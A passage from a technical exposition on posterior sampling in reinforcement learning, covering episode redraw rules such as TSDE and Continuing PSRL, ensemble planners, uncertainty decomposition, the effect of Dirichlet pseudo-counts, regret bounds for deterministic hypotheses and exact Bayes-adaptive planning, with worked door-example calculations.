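The expected total is 0.25 − 250 = −249.75 instead of zero. If the agent redrew on the first reward of 0, it would be +249.75. The example shows only that a proof cannot assume the gaps cancel. It doesn't show anything about the quality of the agent's decisions, since there is only one action.

The proof of an earlier regret bound had assumed this. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published the bound in 2015 for Lazy PSRL, which redraws its model by the doubling rule. Osband and Van Roy concluded that the bound was only a conjecture, but that it might well be true because the algorithm performed well in experiments.

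### A length cap and a doubling rule

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument with an algorithm called TSDE (Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes). It redraws when either of two conditions holds:

- Length cap: the current episode has lasted one step longer than the previous one.
- Doubling rule: the agent has visited some state-action pair more often during the episode than in all its time before the episode.

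The length cap makes the value gaps controllable again. Ouyang and colleagues count costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. Let J(M) be the lowest long-run average cost in model M, and let L_k be the length of episode k. The cap guarantees that L_k is at most L_{k−1} + 1, and the agent already knows L_{k−1} when it makes the draw. So

E[ L_k J(M_k) ] ≤ E[ (L_{k−1} + 1) J(M_k) ] = E[ (L_{k−1} + 1) J(M*) ].

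The equality is the identity from the episodic proof, which holds here because L_{k−1} is part of the past data. Summed over all episodes, the value gaps add at most one unit of regret per episode.

The doubling rule limits how outdated the sampled model can become. Within an episode, the number of visits to a state-action pair can't much more than double. The error after n visits is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the sampled model's error is never much more than √2 times what it would be with up-to-date data. If the agent tries an action it has never taken in that state, the episode ends immediately.

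The two conditions together also limit the number of redraws. The doubling rule can end at most about SA log T episodes in T steps, because each of the SA state-action counts can double only about log T times. Between those endings, each episode is one step longer than the last, so n episodes in a row take at least about n²/2 steps. The total number of episodes is therefore at most √(2SAT log T), so the regret from changing policies grows more slowly than T. The overall regret bound is of order HS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the span, the largest difference in long-run value between two starting states.

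In 500 runs of 100,000 steps each on RiverSwim, TSDE had much lower regret than Lazy PSRL, which has the doubling rule but no length cap. The TSDE paper concludes that the cap also helps in practice. A likely reason is that the doubling rule alone allows very long episodes. If an agent has already spent 5,000 steps swimming left at the left bank and then samples a model in which staying there is optimal, it will stay for about another 5,000 steps. With the cap, no episode in a run of 100,000 steps can be longer than about 450.

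Another algorithm in the test draws a new model whenever the agent returns to one chosen state. It did slightly better than TSDE when that state was the left bank and much worse when it was the third state. An agent that doesn't know the environment can't tell in advance which state to choose. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later adapted TSDE to environments with infinitely many states, such as queues with no maximum length.

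### Redrawing at random

Counting visits requires a table with an entry for every state and action. If the states are images, the agent may never see the same one twice, so the counts are of little use. Theocharous and colleagues (2018) dropped the counts and doubled the time between draws, but their regret bound grows in proportion to time unless certain technical assumptions hold.

*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) introduces Continuing PSRL, which draws a new model with probability 1 − γ at each step and otherwise keeps the current one. This random choice does not depend on anything the agent sees, so an episode's length carries no information about the true model or the sampled one, and the value gaps cancel on average as they do with fixed episodes.

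The agent plans with the discount factor γ, so it multiplies a reward h steps away by γ^h. This is also the probability that it will still be following the same sampled model after h steps. The discounted value of a policy therefore equals the total reward the agent can expect from it before sampling a new model. The agent discounts rewards when planning, but the regret still counts every reward in full.

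With a fixed γ, the agent never plans much further ahead than 1/(1 − γ) steps, and its regret per step need not fall to zero. Xu and colleagues therefore let γ depend on the total running time T, with 1 − γ = √(SA/T). In RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, the agent then samples a new model about every 91 steps in a run of 100,000 steps and about every 913 steps in a run of ten million. If the running time is unknown, the agent can guess a short one and double the guess each time it reaches it. The regret bound has the same form as TSDE's, with a closely related quantity in place of the span.

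In simulations on RiverSwim without resets, Continuing PSRL did about as well as TSDE and much better than the method of Theocharous and colleagues. The same coin flip also works with neural networks, where it determines when the agent switches to another member of an ensemble. But the flips don't depend on what the agent observes, so an episode can continue long after the agent has seen evidence that its sampled model is wrong. About 5% of episodes last more than three times the average length.

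Osband and Van Roy had suggested a gentler alternative, in which the agent draws new transition probabilities at every step but plans on a running average of its draws. If P_t is the draw at step t, the agent plans on

γ × (previous average) + (1 − γ) × P_t.

The running average prevents sudden reversals, but it also removes much of the randomness that makes the agent explore. With γ = 0.9 and a posterior that changes slowly, the average varies less than a quarter as much as a single draw. As γ approaches 1, the agent's behavior approaches planning on the average model.

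*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) describes learning without resets as much less well understood than learning in episodes, and some recent work avoids that setting. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025), for example, uses fixed episodes because guarantees for continuing environments need extra assumptions about their structure.

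### Simulated rollouts with an ensemble

The choice between keeping and replacing a hypothesis also comes up in planning with neural networks. The agent often trains several networks on different resamples of its data and treats this ensemble as a rough posterior, with each network as one hypothesis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a well-known planner of this kind. It uses five networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state. At every real step, PETS simulates many action sequences, running each one 20 times (each run is called a "particle"), and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward.

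Chua and colleagues compared two ways of assigning networks to particles. They call both "trajectory sampling" (TS), which is different from Thompson sampling.

- TS1: each particle picks a network at random at every simulated step.
- TS∞: each particle keeps the same network for the whole simulation.

The algebra at the start of this section shows that TS1 simulates the mean model of the ensemble. TS∞ correctly estimates each action sequence's average value over the networks. In the corridor with swapped controls, if half the networks matched each hypothesis, the estimated value of always pressing a would be 0.5 under TS∞ and 1/32 under TS1. TS∞ also lets the planner separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread among particles with the same network, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread between the averages of different networks.

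Both variants choose the action that looks best on average over the networks, as the mean planner does, so neither is posterior sampling. Chua and colleagues left the use of epistemic uncertainty for exploration to future work.

The ablation swapped one component of the planner at a time on four simulated control tasks: a pole on a cart, two tasks with a robot arm, and a running two-legged "half-cheetah". The type of model mattered more than the method of simulation. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best overall, followed by single probabilistic networks, ensembles of deterministic networks and single deterministic networks. More elaborate ways of simulating uncertainty brought only minor improvements.

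This 2018 result is only weak evidence that keeping one hypothesis is unimportant in general. PETS replans after every real step, which limits the damage from poor long-range forecasts. Its tasks also give frequent feedback on how well the agent is doing, so the networks soon have relevant data.

### Merging the ensemble into one distribution

Some planners replace the ensemble with a single distribution before they plan. The crudest version simulates only the expected next state, whereas the posterior-mean model averages probabilities instead of states. If half the networks predict that a car will pass a tree on the left and half predict that it will pass on the right, the posterior-mean model gives each side a probability of 0.5. The expected state puts the car in the middle, where the tree is.

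Moment matching keeps more information. It replaces the networks' predictions with one normal distribution that has the same mean and variance as their mixture. The variance is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their means. If one network predicts a position of 0 and another a position of 10, each with a variance of 1, the merged distribution has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 + 25 = 26. The merged distribution peaks at 5, but both networks assign almost no probability to positions near 5. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, moment matching was competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on harder ones such as the half-cheetah.

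Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, use moment matching to plan without random simulation. They represent the value of a state as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, whose average under a normal distribution has an exact formula. Their planner, MoCA, uses this formula to calculate the expected value of the next state from the merged mean and variance. Planners usually average a few random samples instead, but when only a narrow range of states is valuable, most samples miss it and these planners may rank the actions wrongly.

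The experiments with MoCA used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, with random noise added to the agent's observations. On both tasks MoCA did better than a version that used only the merged mean, and its advantage grew with the noise. On the pendulum it also beat versions that estimated the same expectation from 4 or 16 samples.

These results support calculating the average exactly, but they don't test whether to average at all. Like the mean model, MoCA treats disagreement between networks as fresh noise at every step, and none of the methods it was compared with kept one network for a whole simulation. MoCA explores by adding random noise to its actions and sometimes choosing one at random, which works on tasks like these but would take exponentially long on the two-ended chain.

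## Deterministic and stochastic transitions

Averaging an ensemble of models into one distribution removes the difference between a fact the agent doesn't know and an event that happens at random. A planner that uses the average model therefore behaves the same way in both cases. Posterior sampling randomises only over what the agent doesn't know, so with the same average forecast it may explore often, rarely or never.

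### Three beliefs about one door

In each episode, an agent again chooses between a safe reward of 0.6 and a door that gives 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. Each of these beliefs gives the door a 0.3 chance of opening on the next try:

- All-or-nothing: the door either always opens, with probability 0.3, or never opens. This is the original door example.
- Known rate: the agent is certain that the door opens at random on 30% of tries.
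- Unknown rate: the door opens at random at some constant rate. The agent's belief about the rate is Beta(3, 7), a Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes with pseudo-counts of 3 openings and 7 failures.

All three beliefs have the same mean model, so the mean planner always takes the safe reward and learns nothing about the door.

Posterior sampling opens the door when it draws an opening rate above 0.6. Under the all-or-nothing belief, it has a 30% chance of doing so in each episode until the first try. Under the known rate, every draw is the same and below 0.6, so it never opens the door. Under the unknown rate, a draw exceeds 0.6 with a probability of about 2.5%, which equals the chance of at most two successes in nine trials that each succeed with probability 0.6.

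| Belief | Sampler opens the door at first | Loss per episode from never opening it | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 30% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Unknown rate | 2.5% | 0.0014 | 0.019 | 0.191 |
| Known rate | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The loss is the average amount by which the door's rate exceeds 0.6, counting zero when it doesn't. The mean planner ignores the door, which is correct when the rate is known and loses very little when it is unknown. In the unknown case, the door is seldom better than the safe reward, and then only slightly.

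The last two columns use a formula from Luis and colleagues that splits the variance of the next state's value under the mean model into the variance between hypotheses and the average variance within them. One try at the door has a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under every belief, but the split differs between beliefs. Luis and colleagues also show that an earlier method for estimating the uncertainty in a policy's value is exact if the environment and the policy are deterministic, but generally overestimates the uncertainty if they are random. In a small stochastic example, it gave a variance of 21.3 at the starting state when the true variance was 15.7. The split matters for exploration because an agent that explores wherever such estimates are high may keep returning to noisy places where it has little left to learn.

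The door is equally likely to open on a single try under all three beliefs, but not on several tries in a row. The chance that it opens three times in a row is 0.3 under the all-or-nothing belief, 0.045 under the unknown rate and 0.027 under the known rate. The two coins in *The Neural Testbed* differ in the same way. The paper recommends flipping the coin with the unknown bias once, then either staying with it or abandoning it forever, depending on the result.

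### Redescribing chance as ignorance

Scott Garrabrant points out in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* that one can always move the randomness inside hypotheses into the uncertainty between them. For the door with the known rate of 30%, the agent could replace its one random hypothesis with a huge number of deterministic ones, each of which fixes the result of every future try in advance. Under one of them, the door might open on days 2, 5 and 6 and stay shut on days 1, 3 and 4. If the agent weights each hypothesis by the probability that a coin with a 30% chance of heads would produce its sequence of results, its forecasts are exactly the same as before.

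Averaging gives the same answer under both descriptions, so the mean planner still takes the safe reward. Posterior sampling now draws a list and tries the door whenever the list has it opening today, which happens in 30% of episodes. Each try rules out the lists that were wrong about that day but gives no information about tomorrow, so the agent never stops trying the door. It earns 0.51 per episode on average, when it could earn 0.6 by always taking the safe reward. It also earned 0.51 at first in the original door example, but there it learned something useful from trying the door.

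In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) call acting on a sampled outcome the "sampling-aleatoric" strategy and acting on a sampled hypothesis the "sampling-epistemic" strategy, which is Thompson sampling. They argue that a sampling-aleatoric agent should learn more slowly, because it seeks out randomness that more data cannot remove.

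In an MDP, the transition probabilities are the same in every episode, which rules out the lists. For the door, this also fixes the division between chance and the agent's uncertainty. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, if the order of the outcomes doesn't affect the agent's forecasts, exactly one distribution over constant rates produces those forecasts. The three beliefs therefore differ in some of their forecasts. If the designer adds the episode number to the state, each episode can have its own unknown outcome, and the division is no longer fixed.

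Garrabrant explains the dependence on the line with a formula. Let q be the probability that the agent opens the door. Under the all-or-nothing belief, the agent picks the better action with probability q if the door always opens and 1 − q if it never does. There are two ways to combine these chances across the hypotheses:

- The ordinary average, 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), is highest at q = 0. An agent that maximises it always takes the action that is most likely to be best.
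- The geometric average, q^0.3 × (1 − q)^0.7, is highest where 0.3/q = 0.7/(1 − q), so at q = 0.3. This is posterior sampling.

Within each hypothesis, posterior sampling still uses an ordinary average to find the best action. Garrabrant calls the border between the two kinds of averaging the "AM-GM boundary", after the arithmetic and geometric means. The mean planner puts all the hypotheses inside a single boundary, so it never acts on a minority hypothesis alone. If the boundaries enclose too little, the agent hardly maximises anything. Garrabrant offers no general rule for where to draw them and thinks it depends on the context. A comment on the essay describes a combination lock for which a sampler that treats every combination as a separate hypothesis keeps guessing when it should pass.

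### One visit or many

Suppose that transitions and rewards are deterministic, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. After one visit to a state-action pair, every hypothesis that remains possible agrees about that pair. This limits PSRL's total regret, because only two things can happen in an episode:

- The agent visits only pairs that it already knows. The sampled model then predicts the path and the reward exactly, so the prediction error is zero.
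- The agent visits at least one new pair. The prediction error is at most H, the length of the episode, and the agent now knows that pair.

The second case can occur at most SA times, once for each state-action pair. Since PSRL's expected regret equals its expected prediction error, its Bayesian regret never exceeds HSA, however many episodes there are. The door has one unknown pair and one-step episodes, so the limit is 1, compared with the exact total of 0.70 worked out earlier. With 20 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the limit is 1,600. Over a million such episodes, the minimax regret rate for stochastic MDPs is about 180,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

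If the set of hypotheses is finite, the sampled policies also eventually earn the optimal reward in every episode. This happens once the agent has tried every route that is best under some remaining hypothesis. It may take many episodes if the decisive hypothesis has a low probability, because the agent has to draw it first.

In a stochastic environment, some uncertainty remains after any number of visits. After n tries of an action that succeeds with probability p, the posterior on p has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the data halves the uncertainty. Osband and Van Roy prove a general version for Dirichlet beliefs. With probability 1 − δ, the sampled average of the next state's value is within 2H√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 2)) of its posterior mean for n > 2, where H is the episode length. For a one-step episode, 102 visits and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.54, about ten times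 the typical error, so it is a guide to how quickly errors shrink but not to their size.

Now suppose the door opens at random on 55% of tries, the safe reward is 0.6, and the agent has tried the door 100 times with 55 successes. The posterior has a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the safe reward is one standard deviation above the mean. A draw from the posterior exceeds 0.6 about 16% of the time, so the agent still tries the door in about 16% of episodes. It loses an average of 0.05 reward each time, or 0.008 per episode.

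The switching fades slowly. If the success rate stays near 55%, the agent opens the door less and less often, so its next 300 tries take roughly 6,000 more episodes. By then it opens the door in about 2% of episodes, and after 1,000 tries in total, in less than 0.1%.

A door whose true rate is closer to the safe reward causes less loss per try but takes much longer to rule out. If the rate is 0.59, the agent still opens the door in about 42% of episodes after 100 tries, and it takes about 10,000 tries to bring this down to 2%. By the time it reaches 2%, the agent has lost about 20 units of reward on a door at 0.55 and about 100 on a door at 0.59. In general, the number of tries grows with the inverse square of the gap between the door's rate and the safe reward, so the total loss grows with the inverse of the gap.

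When two options are nearly equal, someone who has seen all of the agent's data still can't predict its next action. They do know that its expected loss is small, because the agent rarely samples a model in which a clearly worse option looks best. In a deterministic environment that the agent has already explored, they can predict both its route and its reward.

### Three sources of noise

An agent's results can vary for three reasons, and more data affects each one differently. The numbers below are for the door that opens on 55% of tries.

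- The environment's randomness: one try gives 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. This is as large after a million tries as it was at the start. It also makes the observed frequency differ from the true rate, by about 0.05 after 100 tries and 0.005 after 10,000.
- The random draw: two agents with the same prior and the same 100 observations can choose different actions, because each draws its own hypothesis. The spread between draws is also about 0.05 after 100 tries and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
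- The prior: with 55 successes in 100 tries, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 0.549 and the Beta(3, 7) prior gives 0.527. The agent opens the door in about 15% of episodes with the uniform prior and about 6% with Beta(3, 7). The difference between the means shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it is only 0.002 after 1,000 tries.

Running a fixed policy repeatedly in one environment measures the environment's randomness. Drawing many hypotheses from one posterior measures the randomness of the draw, and repeating the calculation with another prior on the same data measures the effect of the prior. A regret curve from a few runs mixes all three effects.

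*Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021) tests the effect of the prior in problems where the agent chooses which of several small Markov chains to advance while the others stay where they are. The researchers ran every algorithm five times on each of 16 random sets of three four-state chains. They kept the correct Dirichlet prior for the transitions but replaced the correct uniform prior for the rewards with a Gaussian-Gamma prior, which has the wrong shape. Plain PSRL appeared more sensitive to this change than a version that used the fact that the chains move separately. The test did not include a wrong prior over transitions.

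### What pseudo-counts do to a sampled model

The three beliefs about the door differ only in m, the total pseudo-count of a Beta(0.3m, 0.7m) prior. The mean is 0.3 for every m. As m approaches zero, the probability concentrates at 0 and 1, which gives the all-or-nothing belief. As m grows without limit, it concentrates at 0.3, the known rate. Beta(3, 7) is the case m = 10.

| Total pseudo-count m | Sampler opens the door at first | After one opening | After one failure |
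|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (all-or-nothing) | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 94% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 22% | 61% | 5.6% |
| 10 (Beta(3, 7)) | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| No limit (known rate) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a low total, a single outcome almost decides the agent's policy. With a high total, the agent barely reacts to it.

The same applies to transitions with many possible next states. Suppose that the agent gives each of S next states a pseudo-count of α. The mean model sends the agent to every state with probability 1/S, whatever α is, so the mean planner starts out the same for every α. The sampled models look completely different. The chance that two tries of one action in a sampled model lead to the same state is, on average,

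(α + 1) / (Sα + 1).

Under a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter α over ten states, the probability that an action taken twice from the same state leads to the same next state is 0.92 for α = 0.01, 0.55 for α = 0.1, 0.18 for α = 1 and 0.11 for α = 10. A sampled model is therefore nearly deterministic when α is small, although the agent does not know which state each action leads to. When α is large, every action leads to all ten states with almost equal probability. Even the flat prior, α = 1, is a strong assumption that most actions are very random.

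The expression also gives the mean probability of a next state after the agent has seen it once. A designer who picks a small α to get nearly deterministic models therefore also gets an agent that is nearly certain of a transition after observing it once.

In their work on stochastic shortest paths, Xu and colleagues allow pseudo-counts of exactly zero, which give a transition zero probability in every draw until the agent observes it and its count becomes positive. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't permit this, because a transition that is impossible under the prior remains impossible. Tiapkin and colleagues do the same in OPSRL and acknowledge that the update is improper. Their prior is a deterministic transition to the imaginary high-reward state, and real states gain probability only as the agent visits them. The pseudo-counts on the imaginary state also prevent the draws from becoming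 certain after one real observation.

### Priors of the wrong kind

In a deterministic environment, one visit is enough to learn a transition, but an agent may use a prior that allows stochastic ones. With ten states and α = 1, the mean probability of the observed next state is then 18% after one visit, 55% after ten and 91% after ninety. After ten trips along a route of five moves, the mean model gives only a 5% chance of completing the route without slipping into another state, although the agent will complete it every time. The mean model may still overestimate the route's value rather than underestimate it, because some of the imagined slips lead to valuable states.

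Dearden, Friedman and Andre (*Model based Bayesian Exploration*, 2013) describe this weakness in problems with many states, where each action usually leads to only a few of them. They recommend a sparse prior due to Friedman and Singer, which treats the set of possible next states as also unknown. Its predictions give most of the probability to states the agent has already reached by that action and reserve a share for new ones. The agent still keeps only counts, but sampling is somewhat harder.

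Measurements of how much the pseudo-count matters are mixed. Osband and Van Roy varied it over several orders of magnitude on a chain of ten states and found PSRL "extremely robust". Only one setting, which made the agent update its reward estimates too quickly, caused failures, and only in some runs. However, a distorted value for the best route does the most damage when there is a good alternative, and every policy on that chain other than always going right has an expected reward of zero.

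*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports less favourable results from comparing PSRL, with α = 1 throughout, with the optimistic algorithm UCRL3 in environments without resets. PSRL did well on RiverSwim with six states but fell behind as the number of states grew. A likely reason is that swimming can only take the agent to a neighbouring state or leave it in place, so a prior that is flat over all states gets worse as the river gets longer. PSRL did strikingly well in grid worlds with two and four rooms. It was not always competitive on randomly generated MDPs, and in one case it did very poorly.

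Structure in the prior can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives the total rewards of BOSS and BEETLE on Strens's five-state chain under three priors. BOSS draws several models from the posterior and plans optimistically over them, and BEETLE approximates exact Bayesian planning.

| Prior | BOSS | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|
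| One unknown slip rate for the whole chain | 3,657 | 3,650 |
| One unknown slip rate per action | 3,651 | 3,648 |
| Separate Dirichlet for every state and action | 3,003 | 1,754 |

The first two priors specify the layout of the chain, so the agent has only one or two numbers to learn, and a slip in any state is evidence about every state. With separate Dirichlet beliefs, the agent has to learn each transition individually, and BEETLE's reward fell by more than half.

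The reverse mistake is to use deterministic hypotheses in a stochastic environment. Suppose the door opens at random on 90% of tries, but the agent holds the all-or-nothing belief. If the first try fails, the agent concludes that the door never opens and loses 0.3 in every later episode. If the first try succeeds, it concludes that the door always opens. The first failure after that has zero probability under every remaining hypothesis, so Bayes' rule divides by zero and the posterior is undefined.

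Small pseudo-counts avoid the division by zero but keep much of the overconfidence. With m = 0.1, a failure on the first try reduces the chance of opening the door from 29% to 1.3%, so the agent waits 74 episodes on average before it tries again, compared with about six under a uniform prior. An agent with a stochastic prior wastes visits in a deterministic environment but still learns the true transition probabilities. If its prior allows only deterministic transitions and the environment is stochastic, it may never learn them.

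Results for bandits also favour moderate settings. *Bayesian Nonparametric Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) models the reward distribution of each arm with a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution to an unlimited number of outcomes. Its concentration parameter acts as the total pseudo-count. When the parameter is near zero, a draw puts almost all its weight on one component, and as it grows, the draw approaches a smooth distribution chosen in advance. The paper tests values from 0.01 to 10. Values of 1 or less did best when the rewards had a single peak, and 1 was most competitive when they came from a mixture. Values from 0.1 to 1 worked satisfactorily in every test.

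In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) compared deterministic neural networks with stochastic ones that predict a normal distribution for the next state. They trained both kinds on 500 recorded episodes for each of five simulated control tasks and planned with ensembles, using the same network throughout each simulated run. Both kinds earned nearly as much reward as planning with the true simulator on four tasks, and both failed on the fifth, which used a humanoid body.

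Chua and colleagues found that stochastic ensembles did better than deterministic ones on their tasks. Lutter and colleagues found the same when they trained the deterministic networks to predict one step ahead. When they trained those networks to predict several steps ahead, the deterministic ensembles did as well or better, and transferred better to new tasks. Stochastic networks needed larger ensembles and noise added to their inputs.

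Most such simulators are deterministic, so the advantage of stochastic networks can't come from capturing real randomness. Lutter and colleagues attribute it to a minimum level of noise in the predictions, which makes it harder for the planner to exploit model errors, and to the network's ability to be less precise in some states. Their planner averaged rewards over the ensemble, so the comparison tests how well each kind of model supports planning and doesn't test exploration by sampling.

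### Kosoy's bound for deterministic hypotheses

The HSA limit depends on the number of states and actions, which may be very large even when there is little to learn. Vanessa Kosoy derived a regret bound for posterior sampling with deterministic hypotheses that instead depends on two properties of the prior.

One is the prior's entropy, E, which is the sum of −p ln p over the probabilities p of the hypotheses and measures how much the agent has to learn. It is ln N for N equally likely hypotheses and lower if the prior favours some of them. For the all-or-nothing door it is 0.61.

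The other is the prediction dimension, D. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of state-action pairs in which the outcomes of the earlier pairs never determine the outcome of the next. In the corridor with swapped controls, D is 1, because one press reveals what every other press will do. D equals SA when every transition could be anything, but it can be far smaller and is never larger. One example is a row of black or white cells that all change together according to one unknown rule. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour, its two neighbours' colours and which of two actions the agent takes. A row of 100 cells has 2^100 states, but D is at most 2³ × 2 = 16 for a row of any length.

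For episodes of one step, the bound is

average regret ≤ 4√( D × E × (1 − γ) / ln 2 ).

The average is a discounted one, with weights (1 − γ)γ^n for episode n, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of episodes that count. Episodes of T steps add a factor of about √T. The proof relates regret to information in three steps:

1. An outcome that isn't the most probable one has a probability of at most 1/2. In a deterministic world, seeing it rules out every hypothesis that predicted something else, and so at least half of the posterior. If an episode gives little information on average, such surprises must be rare.
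2. The dimension limits how many separate surprises the hypotheses can hold. If surprises are rare and D is small, then most of the posterior agrees about the results of most of the policies that the agent might sample.
3. The true hypothesis and the sampled one are draws from the same posterior, so they usually agree as well. The regret of an episode that gives an expected amount of information G is at most 4√(DG/ln 2).

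The total information over all episodes can't exceed the entropy of the prior, and adding up the episodes gives the bound.

For an environment with resets, a simple counting argument gives a stronger bound in the long run. An episode can have a prediction error only if it reaches a state-action pair whose outcome the data do not yet determine. This can happen at most D times, so the total regret is at most D times the episode length. In the door example with γ = 0.999, Kosoy's formula bounds the total discounted loss at about 119, but the actual loss is below 0.70. The entropy bound is more useful when the prior is concentrated on a few hypotheses and the agent has too little time to explore everything.

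Kosoy's *dimensional regret without resets* also covers environments that never reset, as long as they have no traps. The agent divides its time into artificial episodes. Balancing the regret from changing policy against the regret from learning more slowly makes the average regret shrink as the cube root of 1 − γ, rather than the square root as with resets. For an effective horizon of about a million steps, these rates give 0.01 and 0.001 per step, before multiplying by the other factors.

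The first step of the proof fails when transitions are stochastic, because a surprising outcome no longer rules out half of the posterior. Suppose that the door opens on either 55% or 65% of tries, and that the agent considers the two rates equally likely. One try gives an average of 0.005 nats of information, out of the 0.69 (ln 2) that the agent needs to identify the rate. If the two equally likely possibilities were instead that the door always opens or never opens, one try would give all 0.69. A sampling agent can therefore keep choosing the wrong action while learning very little per episode.

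Kosoy tried to extend the entropy argument to stochastic environments, but the resulting regret bounds shrink even more slowly as γ approaches 1. The follow-up instead adapts a confidence-set proof by Osband and Van Roy. Its bound covers stochastic environments without resets and shrinks as the square root of 1 − γ, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is faster than the deterministic bound without resets because of the proof technique, not because randomness helps.

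The drawback is that the new bound depends on the complexity of the set of hypotheses instead of the entropy, so an agent whose prior is nearly certain of the truth gets the same guarantee as one that spreads its prior evenly over the same set. The bound also requires a stricter condition on traps, under which no action can reduce the agent's long-run value even by bad luck. Lu and Van Roy (2019) keep a dependence on the prior by connecting information gain with confidence bounds. Their regret bounds, which cover tabular MDPs, get smaller as the agent's initial uncertainty does.

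## Exact Bayesian planning, which both methods approximate

The regret bounds so far compare a learning agent with one that knew the true MDP from the start. In general, no learner can match that agent, because learning the MDP usually requires giving up some reward. The Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward under the prior, is a fairer standard. The mean planner and posterior sampling both approximate it with less computation.

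### The belief as part of the state

A Bayes-optimal agent also solves an MDP, but a larger one than its environment. Each state of the larger MDP is a pair (s, b), where s is an ordinary state and b is the agent's belief (its current posterior). This Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) formalizes Bellman and Kalaba's idea of treating information as part of the state. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s', Bayes' rule updates its belief from b to b'. With Dirichlet beliefs, b is a table of counts, and b' is the same table with one count increased by 1.

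The agent always knows its own belief, so it also knows the transition probabilities of the larger MDP and has nothing left to learn about it. Murphy gives the Bellman equation:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ × sum over s' of P̄_b(s'|s,a) V(s', b') ].

P̄_b is the posterior-mean transition function under belief b, the same average that the mean planner uses. Here the average causes no error, because the agent recomputes it after every imagined observation. The BAMDP therefore gives the true single-episode value of 0.5 for both the gate that may never open and the corridor with swapped controls, while the mean planner gives 0.969 and 0.031.

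### What the two shortcuts leave out

Replacing b' with b on the right-hand side of the equation gives the mean planner's equation. The belief then stays the same throughout the plan, so the plan doesn't account for what the agent might learn from its observations.

PSRL samples one hypothesis from its belief and plans as if that hypothesis were certainly true, so its plans give no value to information. It explores only because different samples lead to different actions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot deliberately choose an action whose only benefit is information.

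Suppose that the agent in the door example can look behind the door before it chooses, which reduces its reward by 0.1. PSRL never looks, because in every hypothesis it might draw, the agent already knows what is there. The mean planner never looks either, because it plans as if looking would not change its belief. The exact planner looks even if there is only one episode, because looking gives an average reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.62, compared with 0.6 for the safe reward. Its total regret is 0.1, however many episodes follow.

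### The door example solved exactly

Without the option to look, the agent has to open the door to learn what is behind it. Suppose K episodes remain. If the agent opens the door now, it earns 1 in every episode if the door leads to 1. Otherwise it gets nothing this time and takes the safe reward in the other K − 1 episodes. The average total is

0.3 × K + 0.7 × 0.6 × (K − 1) = 0.72K − 0.42.

Always taking the safe reward earns 0.6K. With three episodes left, the totals are 1.74 for opening the door and 1.80 for the safe reward. With four, they are 2.46 and 2.40. The agent should open the door at once if four or more episodes remain, and otherwise always take the safe reward. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing from the safe reward and has fewer episodes left to use what it learns from opening the door.

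An agent that knew the true model would earn 0.72K on average, so the exact planner's expected regret is min(0.12K, 0.42). The table compares this with 0.12K for the mean planner and 0.70(1 − 0.7^K) for posterior sampling.

| Episodes K | Mean planner | Posterior sampling | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
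| 100 | 12.00 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

For up to three episodes, the exact planner and the mean planner choose the same actions. In long runs, posterior sampling loses an average of 0.28 more reward than the exact planner, because in some episodes it takes the safe reward although the door leads to 1.

Guha and Munagala (2014), cited by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, proved that in a two-armed bandit, Thompson sampling chooses the worse arm at most twice as often, on average, as the policy that does so least often. The door example approaches this limit. Over a long run, posterior sampling makes 1.4 wrong choices on average, while an agent that opens the door at once makes 0.7.

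### Why exact planning is rarely possible

The door is easy to solve because one try removes all the agent's uncertainty, so its belief can take only three values. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) builds on this idea with a measure of difficulty that depends on how hard it can be, in the worst case, to gather all the information the agent lacks. An exact planner can use this measure to reduce computation, although the planner described in the paper still requires too much computation to run.

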